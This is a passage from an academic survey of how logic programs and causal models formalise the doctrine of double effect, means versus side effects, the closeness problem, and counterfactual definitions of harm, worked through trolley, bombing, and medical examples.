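They simulated both trolley cases with two people in danger instead of five. In Switch, removing the third person from the side track changes nothing for the two, so that person's death is a side effect. In Footbridge, removing the third person leaves nothing to stop the trolley. Both acts passed every other clause tested, but the push failed the means clause. Checking that clause took about half a second for Switch and a twentieth of a second for Footbridge.

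This test shows whether the rescue needed the person, not whether it needed the harm. Suppose the agent asks a worker to throw the switch, and the worker burns a hand on it. Without the worker, nobody throws the switch and the people on the track die, so the burn wrongly counts as a means to saving them. Deleting only the burn, as Lindner and colleagues would, correctly shows that the rescue did not need it.

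Medical cases are even harder for this test. Suppose a drug shrinks a patient's tumour and makes her nauseous. If we remove every statement about the patient, her tumour does not shrink, so her nausea counts as a means to her treatment. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that the definition becomes unintuitive when two effects involve the same object. This is a serious limitation because doctors often apply the doctrine to treatments that help and harm the same person.

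They also sketch a simpler test for planning programs, in which one effect is a means to another if some action in the plan requires the first and a later action produces the second. By this test, having money is a means to posting a letter if the agent buys bread on the way to the postbox. Lindner and colleagues object that different actions can serve different parts of a goal, which the test ignores. The test also can't handle Footbridge when it is modelled as a single push, because a plan with one action has no later action.

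### Two men on the bridge

Suppose two men are standing on the bridge, each heavy enough to stop the train alone. The agent pushes both at once, the train kills them and stops, and the five live. If it is wrong to use one man's death as a means, it can hardly be acceptable to use two.

The table gives the result of each main test for this case and the originals. Except for the Switch and Footbridge results already described as published, the entries are reconstructions. They assume that the model treats being hit and dying as one thing and, in the last column, that the counterfactual tests record each man's death separately.

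| Test | Is the death a means in Switch? | In Footbridge? | With two men? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written label | No | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual query | No | Yes | No |
| Four rules of Berreby and colleagues (2015) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Single rule of Berreby and colleagues (2017) | No | No | No |
| Deleting effects from a plan | No | Yes | No |
| HERA | No | Yes | No |
| Removing the people involved | No | Yes | No |

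Four of the tests go wrong in the last column because they remove only one death at a time. Without one man's death, the other man still stops the train, so neither death seems necessary. HERA would forbid pushing one man but permit pushing two, provided the modeller rated pushing itself as neutral.

The solution to the light-and-candle example does not help here because it deletes only one fact, "the room is illuminated", from several actions. This case has two different harmful facts, and the definition never deletes both together.

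A programmer could test groups of harms and count a group as a means if cancelling all of it makes the good result disappear. The group would have to be as small as possible, because otherwise an unrelated injury would count as a means whenever the program tested it together with a death that really was a means. Halpern's fuller definition of causation works this way, but the HERA paper leaves that definition out as unnecessary for its examples.

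The 2015 rules avoid the problem because they follow what actually happened. The train hit the men, and that collision kept it from reaching the five. But these rules rely on the program's account of prevention and share its faults. If the rails beyond the bridge are missing, so that the five were never in danger, the program still treats the collision as saving them.

### Should a program treat every means as intended?

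The tests also differ in what they do about intention.

| Approach | What the modeller supplies | What the program works out | Means and intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early programs of Pereira and Saptawijaya | A label for each kind of killing | Whether a decision breaks the rule against intentional killing | Merged in the label |
| Later counterfactual query | Causal rules and observations | Whether the good result depends on the harm | The query itself covers only means |
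| Berreby and colleagues, 2015 | Preconditions, effects and rights | What caused or prevented what | Merged in one set of rules |
| Lindner and colleagues, plans | Actions, events, values and a goal | Whether the goal depends on the harm | Separate, with the goal as the intention |
| HERA | Equations, values and intentions | Whether a good consequence depends on a bad one | Separate |
| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | Events, values and obligations | Intentions, and whether the good effect depends on those harmed | Separate |

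Berreby and colleagues equate using an event as a means with intending it. They add that the two conditions differ in a program only if the model represents intentions explicitly.

There are good reasons to treat the harm and the means of preventing the greater harm as one. Someone who plans to save five people by stopping a train with a man's body plans for the train to hit him. If the planner claims that he intended only to save the five, he has left out how he planned to do it.

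The programs with separate clauses allow this omission. In the planning model, the agent's only goal in Footbridge is for the five to live, so the push satisfies both conditions on intention. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord derive the agent's intentions from its obligation to save the two people on the track. The third person's death is not among those intentions, so the push passes the intention clause. HERA's lying robot passes for the same reason. In all three programs, only the means clause rules out a harm that the agent deliberately uses, because the clause meant to forbid intended harm has no effect on it.

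But some harms are intended without being means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars, each of which has to hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Their actions and results are the same, but only the car without this intention complies with double effect. A person who throws the switch because he hates the man on the side track poses the same problem. His hatred doesn't change the causal route, so the merged rules permit what he does.

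The 2015 rules can also forbid an act whose harm the agent neither wanted nor expected. Suppose someone shouts to warn the five, without noticing a man on the bridge. The shout startles him, he falls, and the train hits him and stops. The rules forbid the shout because his death saves the five. The merged rule treats a causal route as evidence of a plan, which is reasonable only if the agent knew the route in advance.

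Even when an agent foresees that a harm will prevent a greater one, causing it may still be permissible. The philosopher Frances Kamm's *doctrine of triple effect* allows an agent to use a harm as a means provided the agent does not intend it. A program that merges means with intention cannot represent her view. A program with separate clauses could drop the means clause and keep the intention clause. But without the means clause, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's simulation would permit the push, because no other clause forbids it. To work alone, the intention clause would need a fuller account of what the agent intends, including the intermediate steps of the plan.

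A program cannot infer an agent's intentions solely from the values the agent assigns to outcomes. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out that most people would value winning a million dollars highly, but few intend to win it, because they know how unlikely it is. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that anyone who wants to verify a machine's compliance with double effect needs access to its intentions and to what it regards as forbidden. Verification is impossible if the verifier can see only the machine's inputs and actions. Asking the machine to state its intentions helps only if it reports them honestly.

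Another argument is that intention usually does not affect whether an action is permissible. Saptawijaya and Pereira summarise the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's distinction between using moral principles to decide whether an action is permissible and using them to assess how someone decided what to do. A person can do a permissible thing for bad reasons. On this view, intention seems to settle the trolley cases only because people confuse the two uses. Scanlon allows exceptions, including threats, discrimination, failed attempts at wrongdoing, and acts that belong to a larger impermissible course of action.

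A programmer who accepts this could keep a causal test for means and move intention into a separate assessment of the agent. The program would then permit the man who hates the person on the side track to throw the switch, and could still report what was wrong with his reasons. But the means condition would lose its usual justification, which is that using a death as a means is wrong because it involves intending the death. The programmer would have to explain why it matters how the deaths come about when the same number of people die either way.

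## How the description of the scene changes the verdict

In Footbridge, the man's death and the blocking of the track happen together. A modeller can record them as one fact or two without changing who lives and who dies. But a more detailed model can change the results of the tests for means, so that a death counts as a side effect instead of a means.

### Splitting "dead on track"

In their planning model of Footbridge, Lindner and colleagues give the man one variable with two values, on the bridge or "dead on track". His death counts as a means because deleting the effect of the push removes both his death and his position on the track.

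The model can instead use two variables for the man, one for where he is and one for whether he is alive. The push changes both. The tram still kills the five if he stays on the bridge, so each choice leads to the same deaths as before. But we can now remove his death without changing his position. The five still survive when he is alive on the track, so his death is no longer a means of saving them. His position on the track is still a means, but it counts as a harm only if the modeller gives it a negative value.

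The table applies the five conditions of double effect to the push. In the last column, the modeller also rates pushing as neutral, as Berreby and colleagues do, instead of giving it the published model's −1.

| Condition | One fact | Two facts | Two facts, pushing neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action is bad in itself | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| The goal includes something good | Holds | Holds | Holds |
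| The goal includes nothing bad | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| No harm is a means to the goal | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| The final state has positive total value | Holds (4) | Holds (4) | Holds (4) |
| Verdict | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |

After the split, the program forbids the act only because pushing has a negative value, and that value doesn't apply to other ways of getting the man onto the track. Pereira and Saptawijaya's *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* includes a case called Drop Man, in which the agent throws a switch that drops a heavy man from a footbridge into the trolley's path. Lindner and his co-authors rate pulling the lever in Switch as neutral. If a modeller also rates throwing the switch in Drop Man as neutral and uses two variables for the man, the program permits dropping him.

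### Splitting the crash

In Berreby and colleagues' 2015 program, the means rule forbids the push because the crash that kills the man also keeps the train from reaching the five people. The program treats that crash as undesirable only because it takes away the man's right to life.

Suppose instead that the crash stops the train and injures the man, and that he dies of his injuries one step later. The crash still prevents the deaths of the five, because the train could otherwise have reached them. But if the right to life is the only right in the model, the crash is no longer undesirable. The man's death is undesirable, but it prevents nothing, so the means rule doesn't apply.

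Nothing else in the program forbids the push. Pushing by itself counts as indifferent, and the proportionality rules don't forbid an exchange of one death for five. The finer version therefore has two answer sets instead of one in the scene that offers both the switch and the push.

If the modeller added a right to bodily integrity, the crash would violate it, and the rule would again forbid the push. But the modeller could also split the crash once more, into a contact that stops the train and an injury that follows from the contact. The verdict would then stay the same only if the modeller counted the contact itself as a harm.

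### The closeness problem

In the 1967 essay that introduced the runaway tram, Philippa Foot also describes explorers trapped in a cave with rising water because a large man is stuck in the only exit. If they used dynamite to clear the way, they could claim that they intended only to blow him to pieces and that his death was a side effect. Foot thought this absurd because blowing him to pieces is too close to killing him for the doctrine of double effect to separate the two. But she gave no general rule for deciding when two effects are too close to separate. Philosophers call the difficulty of finding such a rule the *closeness problem*.

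Jonathan Bennett argued that even a bomber who attacks civilians to terrify the enemy need not strictly intend their deaths. The bomber only needs them to seem dead until the war ends. If they came back to life afterwards, the plan would have worked just as well.

Bennett's argument also applies to a program. In their 2017 paper on counterfactuals, Pereira and Saptawijaya model terror bombing as a chain in which the bombs hit a civilian target, civilians die, the deaths terrify the enemy, and the war ends. If we cancel the deaths, the war does not end, so the program forbids the bombing. A modeller who followed Bennett could instead write that the bombs leave the civilians lifeless until the war ends, that this terrifies the enemy, and that permanent death is a separate result of the bombing. If we then cancelled the permanent deaths, the war would still end, so the program would permit the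 bombing.

In both examples, the split turns a chain into a fork. In the original model, the act leads to the death, which leads to the good result. In the finer model, the act leads separately to the death and to the good result. Under a counterfactual test, a death counts as a means in the chain but not in the fork. Adding physical detail tends to produce forks because something other than the death usually brings about the good result. A body's mass stops a train, for example, whether or not the person survives.

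In the bombing example, the query gives opposite answers when the problem is represented at different levels of detail. This counts against Pereira and Saptawijaya's suggestion that modellers who use counterfactuals don't need to represent a problem in subtle detail.

A rule for closeness is too broad if it counts a harm as part of the means whenever the harm is certain to follow from the means. In Switch, diverting the train is a means of saving the five, and the death on the side track is certain to follow, so that death would count as part of the means too. A rule that requires the harm to be logically inseparable from the means is too narrow, because there is no contradiction in a person surviving an explosion.

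#### Quinn's proposal

Warren Quinn proposed asking instead whether the agent deliberately involves someone to achieve a purpose through that involvement, and whether the person is harmed as a result. The harm itself need not be useful. In Footbridge, the agent uses the man's presence on the track, and he dies because he is there. In Switch, the agent has no use for the person on the side track. Quinn's test also covers cases like the cave, where the agent removes someone who is in the way, though he thought exploiting a person's presence was worse.

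A program could apply this idea by cancelling the man's involvement and checking whether both the good result and the harm disappear. In the planning model with two variables, deleting his move to the track makes the five die, so the rescue depends on it. But in this model the push itself kills him, so he still dies on the bridge, which is wrong. To use this test, the modeller has to add detail to the published model so that the tram kills him when it reaches him on the track. His death and the rescue then both depend on his being there, and the program can forbid the push.

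The older programs with hand-written labels are close to Quinn's proposal. Pereira and Saptawijaya write the stopping of the train and the killing as separate facts, and the label depends on whether a person's body stops the train. In their Collapse Bridge case, the agent drops a footbridge onto the track while a man is standing on it. The bridge stops the train, so the label doesn't apply, although the man dies in the fall. In Drop Man, the man's body stops the train, so the label applies. Separating the death from the obstruction can't change these results because the programs already separate them.

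But Quinn's question also picks out some ordinary cooperation, such as that of a worker who burns a hand while throwing the switch for the agent, because the same involvement leads to both the rescue and the burn. Most people would want to know whether the worker had agreed to the risk, so a program would also have to represent consent.

### Testing who is affected

*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Bentzen and Lindner, 2017) presents a test that concerns people instead of harms. The test is based on Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means, but always also as ends. The paper extends HERA's models with a list of people and a record of which actions and consequences affect each person, positively or negatively.

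They define being treated as a means in two ways:

- *Reading 1*: the action, or something it causes, affects the person and brings about one of the agent's goals.
- *Reading 2*: the action, or something it causes, affects the person, whether or not it serves a goal.

"Causes" and "brings about" refer to the but-for test. An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects them positively and none affects them negatively. An action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

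An action can fail this test without harming anyone. In one example, Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice's delight. Alice's happiness brings about Bob's goal but isn't part of it, so the test forbids the gift. The gift becomes permissible if Bob also aims to make Alice happy. Bentzen and Lindner accept that, by the same reasoning, a taxi passenger must include the driver's earnings among their goals. The test can also be more permissive than double effect. It allows someone to have a leg amputated to survive, because the goal benefits the person harmed.

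The test can forbid the push in Footbridge even after we separate the death from the obstruction. The man's death doesn't bring about the goal, but the push does, and so does his presence on the track. If the modeller records that either of these affects him, whether or not it harms him, Reading 1 implies that he is treated as a means. The goal of saving the five does not benefit him, so the push is impermissible. The test also forbids pushing two men at once if the model records that the push affects both, because the rescue depends on the push even though it doesn't depend on either man alone.

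However, the same feature causes a problem in Switch. Bentzen and Lindner say Reading 1 permits pulling the lever because the person on the side track is not treated as a means. This is true if the model records only that his death affects him. But their definition also allows an action to affect someone directly. In another example, Bob borrows money he will never repay, and they record that the borrowing itself affects the lender. If a modeller likewise records that pulling the lever affects the person on the side track, that action both affects him and saves the five. Reading 1 then forbids pulling the lever, although the equations and the deaths are unchanged.

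Reading 1 avoids the problem of how to divide events, but its verdict depends on which event the modeller says affects each person. Reading 2 counts the death wherever it occurs in the causal structure, so neither change alters its verdict, but it forbids both throwing the switch and pushing the man. The modeller must choose between the readings.

### The Loop case

Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1985 *Loop* case adds a piece of track to Switch, so that the side track curves round and rejoins the main track. A train that follows it would reach the five from the other direction, but a large man is standing on the side track. If the agent diverts the train, it hits him and stops. Thomson thought an extra stretch of track could hardly make a permissible act impermissible. But double effect seems to imply that it does, because the collision with the man now saves the five.

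The difference can be written as an equation. As before, *A* stands for the agent's act, *O* for the one person's death and *F* for the deaths of the five. In all three cases, *O* = *A*.

| Case | Equation for the five | What happens to the five if the agent acts but the one person does not die? | What happens to the five if the agent does not act but the one person dies anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
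| Switch | *F* = 1 − *A* | They live | They die |
| Loop | *F* = 1 − *A* × *O* | They die | They die |
| Footbridge | *F* = 1 − *O* | They die | They live |

HERA's test for means depends only on the answer to the question in the third column, so it forbids the act in both Loop and Footbridge. It does not account for the difference shown in the last column, which is that in Loop the man's death cannot save the five unless the agent also diverts the train.

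Other tests give different results. If we add a link from the side track to the main track in the 2015 program of Berreby and colleagues, the crash into the man prevents the crash into the five, so the program forbids throwing the switch. In a similar extension of the planning model, the means test of Lindner and colleagues permits pulling the lever, but only because, as in Switch, the tram kills the man and the agent's own action has no harmful effect for the test to delete.

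#### Acting because of a harm

Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect partly to explain why diverting the train in Loop could be permissible. She distinguishes acting *in order to* bring about an effect from acting *because* the effect will occur. In her example, a host wants to throw a party for fun but wouldn't if it meant cleaning up alone. The host expects the guests to feel indebted and help. The host therefore throws the party because the guests will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way.

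Kamm sees the same structure in Loop. The agent diverts the train to remove the original threat to the five. This creates a new threat, since the train could come round the loop, but the man's body will stop it. The agent therefore acts because the train will hit the man, but not necessarily in order to make it hit him.

S. Matthew Liao objects that even if the distinction is real, it doesn't seem to apply to Loop, and he questions whether it matters morally. The party case clearly differs from Loop in at least one way, since the party can be fun even if the guests feel no debt, but the agent in Loop cannot save the five unless the train hits the man.

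Pruss (2022) argues that another distinction between the cases is hard to maintain, namely that only the party has a "defeater", a fact that threatens to make the original plan unreasonable. The mess does not really threaten the plan to hold the party, because the host knows all along that someone will clean it up. If a defeater only has to look threatening on its own, the train's path round the loop could also be one, even though the agent knows that the man will stop the train.

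#### Encoding "because" in a program

Pereira and Saptawijaya first handled the distinction with labels. In one version of Loop, the side track may be empty or already have a man on it. If the track is empty, the agent can divert the train and push a man in front of the train. The program labels the outcome "standing hitting" if the man was already there and "placing hitting" if the agent put him there. Under their version of triple effect, only "placing hitting" counts as intentional killing, so the program permits diverting the train towards a man already on the track but forbids pushing one onto it. In their versions for double effect, hitting a man already there counts as intentional.

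Their later program replaces the labels with two counterfactual queries:

1. Would the five have died if the train had not hit the man?
2. Would the train have missed the man if nobody had pushed him onto the track?

The answer to the first question is yes in both versions, so double effect forbids both acts. That question concerns only the collision, so separating the death from the collision doesn't change the answer. In the original Loop, the answer to the second question is no because nobody pushed the man onto the side track, so Pereira and Saptawijaya conclude that triple effect permits diverting the train. If the agent has to push him there, the answer to both questions is yes, and triple effect forbids the plan.

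The second query tests how the man came to be on the track, not the agent's reason for diverting the train. Someone who diverts the train because he wants to kill the man passes the test if the man was already there. The test would also permit terror bombing, because the civilians already lived in the target area, even though killing them is a means of ending the war. Pereira and Saptawijaya don't apply the query to that case, and Kamm would not want this result, since a terror bomber drops the bombs in order to kill.

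The query's result also depends on how the modeller divides the scene into actions. Suppose a single lever diverts the train and tips the man onto the side track. The program contains no separate act of pushing, so the printed query permits pulling the lever. A better query would check whether any of the agent's actions put the man on the side track.

A program with explicit intentions could represent Kamm's distinction more directly. Berreby and colleagues planned to study triple effect after finding a way to express intentions. But the modeller would still have to decide whether to count hitting the man as an intention in the Loop case, and Kamm and her critics disagree about that.

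### What could constrain the modeller?

One option is a fixed rule for dividing a story into events, but the obvious rules give bad results.

- *Separate everything that could physically come apart.* Very few deaths would count as means, because a plan usually needs something that accompanies the death and not the death itself.
- *Combine effects that always occur together in the model.* In Switch, the train's departure from the main track always goes with a death on the side track. If we combine them into one fact, deleting it makes the five die, so the death becomes a means and the program forbids throwing the switch.
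- *Treat each physical happening as one event.* In Collapse Bridge, the falling bridge kills the man and stops the train. A program that treats the fall as one event would forbid dropping the bridge, although the man's presence contributes nothing to the rescue.

Modellers can also divide a harm among several agents. Pereira and Saptawijaya describe two allied countries that carry out a terror bombing together. Either country's killings would be enough to terrify the enemy, so the war still ends if only one country's killings are cancelled. Pereira and Saptawijaya cancel both because they treat the bombing as a joint action by a single agent. This gives the expected verdict, but the modeller has to notice that the killings are part of one action.

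Another option is to let modellers divide events as they like and then check whether the verdict stays the same under a more detailed description. The finer model would have to predict the same harms for every choice. A program could automate part of this check by splitting events that have several effects and rerunning the test. An event with four effects can be divided into smaller events in 14 ways, and one with ten effects in 115,974 ways. Separating each harmful effect from the rest, one at a time, would take less computation.

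This check would reveal the problem with the crash in Footbridge, because the means rule no longer forbids the push once we separate the man's death from the stopping of the train. The verdict on Switch would stay the same, because nothing that happens to the person on the side track helps the five. A test based on Quinn's question would also give the same verdict on Footbridge, provided the finer model still represents the man's death as a result of his presence on the track.

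Adding detail to a description can also make a program stricter. In the example from Lindner and colleagues, an event achieves the goal if a neutral fact and a harmful fact are both true or both false. The harm counts as a means because deleting it alone would stop the event from achieving the goal. If we combine the two facts into one, deleting the combined fact makes both false, so the event still achieves the goal and the combined fact is not a means.

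An automatic check can split only what the model lists separately. It can divide the crash, which has two effects in the program, but not "dead on track", which is a single value. Only someone who understands the words can tell that this value combines a death with a position. If a person finds such a split and it changes the verdict, the modeller has to give a moral reason for treating the two parts as one.

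## Weighing a prevented harm against a caused one

Even when a death is a side effect and not a means, the doctrine of double effect permits the act only if it does enough good. In Switch, the only good the act does is prevent five deaths. A program has to give those prevented deaths a weight before it can compare them with the death on the side track, and small differences in how it weights them can reverse the verdict.

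### Comparing numbers of people

Berreby and colleagues weigh an event by the number of people it involves, so the crash into the five has a weight of 5 and the crash on the side track a weight of 1. Their proportionality rule, as printed, forbids an act that causes both a desirable and an undesirable event if the undesirable one involves more people.

This rule never applies to Switch, because the model contains no desirable event such as saving the five. Berreby and colleagues say that three more rules are necessary to cover the other combinations of causing and preventing, but they do not print them. Switch needs a rule like this one:

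*An act is impermissible if it causes an undesirable event involving N1 people, prevents an undesirable event involving N2 people, and N1 is greater than N2.*

Throwing the switch causes a crash involving one person and prevents a crash involving five, so the rule does not forbid it. If five people are on the side track and one is on the main track, N1 is 5 and N2 is 1, and the rule forbids throwing the switch. The switch still causes one crash and prevents the other, and the deaths on the side track are still side effects. In the scene that requires either the switch or the push, reversing the numbers leaves no permissible action, because pushing still breaks the rule about means.

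With one person on each track, neither number is greater, so the rule permits killing one person to save another. This fits Berreby and colleagues' wording of the condition, which requires only that the good effect be at least equivalent to the bad one.

A harder problem is that the rule compares events in pairs. Suppose an act causes a crash that kills two people and prevents two other crashes, one that would have killed five people and one that would have killed one. The act passes when compared with the first prevented crash but fails when compared with the second, since two is more than one. If the person in the second prevented crash had never been in danger, the rule would have permitted the act, so saving an extra life makes it impermissible. The rule can also permit an act that causes more deaths than it prevents. An act that causes six separate crashes, each killing one person, passes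 if it prevents a single crash that would have killed five. Adding up the weights on each side before comparing them would correct both mistakes.

### What is a survivor worth?

Lindner and colleagues give each fact a value and add up the values of the facts that hold at the end of the plan. They do not count prevented events. In their model of Switch, each living person is worth 1 and each dead person is worth −1.

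| | The one person | The five | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pulls the lever | −1 | 5 | 4 |
| The agent does nothing | 1 | −5 | −4 |

Their version of double effect requires a positive total, so pulling the lever passes.

If the modeller regards death as bad but gives no value to staying alive, pulling the lever totals −1 and doing nothing totals −5. Pulling is still better by four deaths, and utilitarianism still permits it, but double effect forbids it on two grounds. The total is no longer positive, and the agent's goal, that the five are alive, no longer contains anything of positive value.

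Both scales look reasonable, but the choice between them decides the case because the agent gets credit for preventing the deaths only through the value of survival. If each survivor is worth *s* and each death −1, pulling the lever totals 5*s* − 1, which is positive only if *s* is more than 0.2.

An action also gets this kind of credit for people who were never in danger. Suppose five people are on the side track and one is on the main track, so that pulling the lever has a total of 1 − 5 = −4. If the modeller adds ten spectators on a nearby hill, each worth 1 because they are alive, the total rises to 6. The other conditions of double effect still hold, so the program permits killing five people to save one.

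The formula does not quite match the explanation that Lindner and colleagues give of it. They say that the effects of the action must be good overall, but the formula adds up everything in the final state, including facts that the action did not affect. Subtracting the total for doing nothing would remove this problem:

| | Pulling the lever | Doing nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published values | 4 | −4 | 8 |
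| Only deaths count | −1 | −5 | 4 |
| Numbers reversed, ten spectators | 6 | 14 | −8 |

The difference is positive on both scales in the original case and negative when the numbers are reversed, with or without spectators. The condition on the agent's goal would need the same change, so that a goal is good if it is better than what would otherwise happen.

### Better or worse than what?

Subtracting the total for doing nothing makes inaction the *baseline*, the state of affairs against which an outcome counts as a harm or as a harm prevented. At least two other baselines are possible, and the choice among them changes how the five are counted.

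| Baseline | The five after the agent pulls the lever | The one person |
|---|---|---|
| The state before the act | No change, since they were alive before | Worse off |
| What would have happened otherwise | Better off | Worse off |
| What people are entitled to, here their lives | They have what they are entitled to | Worse off |

Only the second baseline gives the program a benefit to weigh against the death.

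The state before the act is the easiest baseline to compute because it requires no counterfactual. Lindner and colleagues describe a 1994 do-no-harm principle by Weld and Etzioni that uses this baseline. It permits harm in the final state if the same harm was already there at the start. This suits a robot that should leave a room no worse than it found it. But the baseline does not include harm that has yet to happen, such as harm from a train that has not yet arrived.

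If harm is measured against what would have happened otherwise, an agent can get credit for preventing harm because it had planned something worse. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, discuss an example by the philosophers Carlson, Johansson and Risberg in which the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes. If he had not done that, he would have sprayed both. Batman is better off than he would have been, but the Joker has clearly harmed him.

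An entitlement avoids this result, since Batman is entitled to have nobody spray him at all. But it gives the agent in Switch no credit unless the program also compares how far people fall short of their entitlements under each option. Pulling the lever leaves one person short, and doing nothing leaves five. That comparison again requires the program to work out what would happen otherwise.

### Harm compared with a default action

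Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm by comparing an act with a default action that the modeller chooses. Suppose the agent does *a*, with outcome *y*. Let *y*′ stand for an outcome that the default action might have had, and let *U* be how good an outcome is for the person affected. When the possible outcomes form a finite list and their value does not depend on the act itself, the harm is

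*h*(*a*, *y*) = Σ P(*y*′ | *a*, *y*) × max(0, *U*(*y*′) − *U*(*y*)).

The sum covers every possible *y*′, and P is the probability of *y*′ given what actually happened. An outcome adds to the harm only if it would have been better for the person. The formula for benefit swaps *U*(*y*′) and *U*(*y*), so an outcome adds to the benefit only if it would have been worse, which makes preventing a harm a benefit. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the act and the default.

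They introduce the idea with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. 80% of patients survive under either treatment.

| | Patients who survive | Harm: patients who die but would have lived untreated | Benefit: patients who live but would have died untreated |
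|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 30% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 40% |

A program that evaluates only outcomes cannot distinguish the treatments. To prefer the first, it has to penalise harm more heavily than it rewards benefit. Richens and colleagues do this by subtracting λ times the harm from the utility, where λ is the agent's *harm aversion*. With λ = 0, the agent is indifferent between the treatments, and with any higher value it chooses the first.

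Their definition covers one affected person, but we can extend it to Switch by adding up the harms and benefits to everyone. If the default is doing nothing, pulling the lever has a benefit of 5 and a harm of 1. These figures are the same whether we score a life as 1 and a death as 0, or a life as 0 and a death as −1, because the formula uses only the difference between the two. After the penalty, the act has a net value of 5 − (1 + λ), so the agent pulls the lever only if λ is less than 4. Pushing the man in Footbridge has the same figures. The measure could therefore replace the proportionality condition but not the condition on means.

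An investment example shows why it can matter who or what causes a loss. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, though the actual return varies widely. Her software assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return $80. An assistant that penalises variation never chooses the guaranteed $10, because this would not change the variation. If the penalty is high enough, it cancels the investment, which prevents some losses but costs Alice $20 on average. An assistant that penalises only the harm it causes never cancels. It takes the guaranteed $10 if its harm aversion is high. Otherwise, it multiplies the investment by 20.

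Richens and colleagues prove a general result behind this example. Any objective that scores only acts and outcomes, and ignores what would have happened otherwise, will favour a needlessly harmful act under some change in how acts lead to outcomes, given mild assumptions. The proof does not show that such a change is likely.

Their main numerical result concerns aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. Using a model fitted to data from randomised trials, they found that a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%. With λ = 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. "Harm" here means that a patient's symptoms improve less than they would have without the drug, so it excludes side effects. No trial can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, so the 90% figure depends on the model's assumptions about individual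 patients.

#### Golf clubs and robbers

The choice of default matters most when someone fails to help. Alice could give Bob a set of golf clubs but decides not to. Bob would have been happier with them, yet most people would say she merely failed to benefit him. Richens and colleagues get this result by making "Alice does not give Bob the clubs" the default. Her action then matches the default, so the harm is zero. If Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over. If having the clubs is worth 1 to Bob and not having them is worth 0, her refusal causes a harm of 1.

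In another case, Alice steals Bob's clubs, but if she had not, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Bob ends up without clubs either way, so the formula gives a harm of zero even with "Alice does not steal" as the default. Richens and colleagues therefore add a second measure, *direct harm*, which ignores the effect of Alice's act on Eve. To calculate it, they remove Alice's theft but hold fixed the fact that Eve did not rob Bob. Bob then keeps his clubs, so the direct harm is 1.

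The two measures also disagree when a smaller harm prevents a larger one. In one story, Bob has $2 and Alice steals $1 from him. The theft puts him on his guard, so Eve cannot steal the full $2 as she had planned. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death. Alice is too far away to stop her but can shoot Bob, who then dies painlessly. Both stories have the same causal model with different labels.

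Richens and colleagues think that Alice harmed Bob in the first story but not in the second. To get these results, they use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting. If they used total harm for both, the thief would get credit for saving Bob $1. They justify using total harm for the shooting by pointing out that Alice fired to affect what Eve did, but the causal model does not contain this intention.

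### A car that drives into a fence

Beckers and colleagues use a default *utility* instead of a default action. This is a level of well-being, and an outcome can be a harm only if it falls below that level. An act harms someone if it meets the first two conditions below, and *strictly* harms them if it meets all three with the same alternative:

1. The outcome is worse for the person than the default utility.
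2. The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.
3. The alternative would not in fact have led to something worse.

"Caused" has the meaning that Halpern gives it, so the modeller may hold other facts at their actual values while changing the act.

Their main example is a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead. Bob, the driver of the self-driving car, would need ten seconds to take control, but the cars will collide in eight. The self-driving car drives into the safety fence and injures Bob. If it had done nothing, the collision would have injured him much more severely. Being unhurt is worth 1 to Bob, the injury from the fence 0.5, and the injury from the collision 0.

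If the default is that Bob is unhurt, the first condition is met. The second is also met, but only because the modeller keeps fixed the fact that the car did not hit the stationary car. With that fact fixed, Bob is unhurt if we remove the turn into the fence. The comparison is with a drive in which nothing prevents the collision, yet it does not happen. The prevented harm therefore counts only under the third condition. Without the turn, the collision would have happened and left Bob worse off, so the car harmed him but did not strictly harm him. Beckers and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer could admit the harm and argue that it was justified.

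Bob disagrees. He says he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If the model includes alerting him as a third option, and he is right about his driving, then the car strictly harmed him, because an alert would have left him unhurt. The definition shows that the two sides disagree about which options the car had, though it does not settle the dispute.

The same question arises when Veronica pulls Betty out of a fast-moving river by the arm and breaks it. Veronica does not harm Betty if the only other option is to let her drown. If Veronica could have rescued Betty without breaking her arm, the broken arm is a harm if the default is that Betty is uninjured, but not if the default is that she drowns.

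The default alone would not be enough to define harm. A patient with an incurable disease may have an operation that can bring only temporary relief. The patient is still below the default of being healthy afterward, but it would be wrong to say that a successful operation harmed them. The second condition excludes this case because no alternative would have given the patient a better outcome.

In Switch, the third condition cannot excuse the agent, because the harm and the benefit fall on different people. The person on the side track would have lived if the agent had done nothing, so pulling the lever strictly harms that person. To justify the act, a program must also count the benefit to the five, but this definition only determines whether someone was harmed, not how much, and it does not define benefit.

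### Disputes over the two definitions

Both definitions respond to philosophers who doubt that harm has a workable definition. According to Beckers and colleagues, Ben Bradley called the notion a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it. He considered two of his objections to counterfactual accounts especially serious. Such accounts miss a harm when something else would have caused it anyway, as in the robbery, and they count every failure to benefit someone as a harm, as with the golf clubs. Both groups answer him by holding some facts fixed and choosing a suitable default, but each objects to how the other does this.

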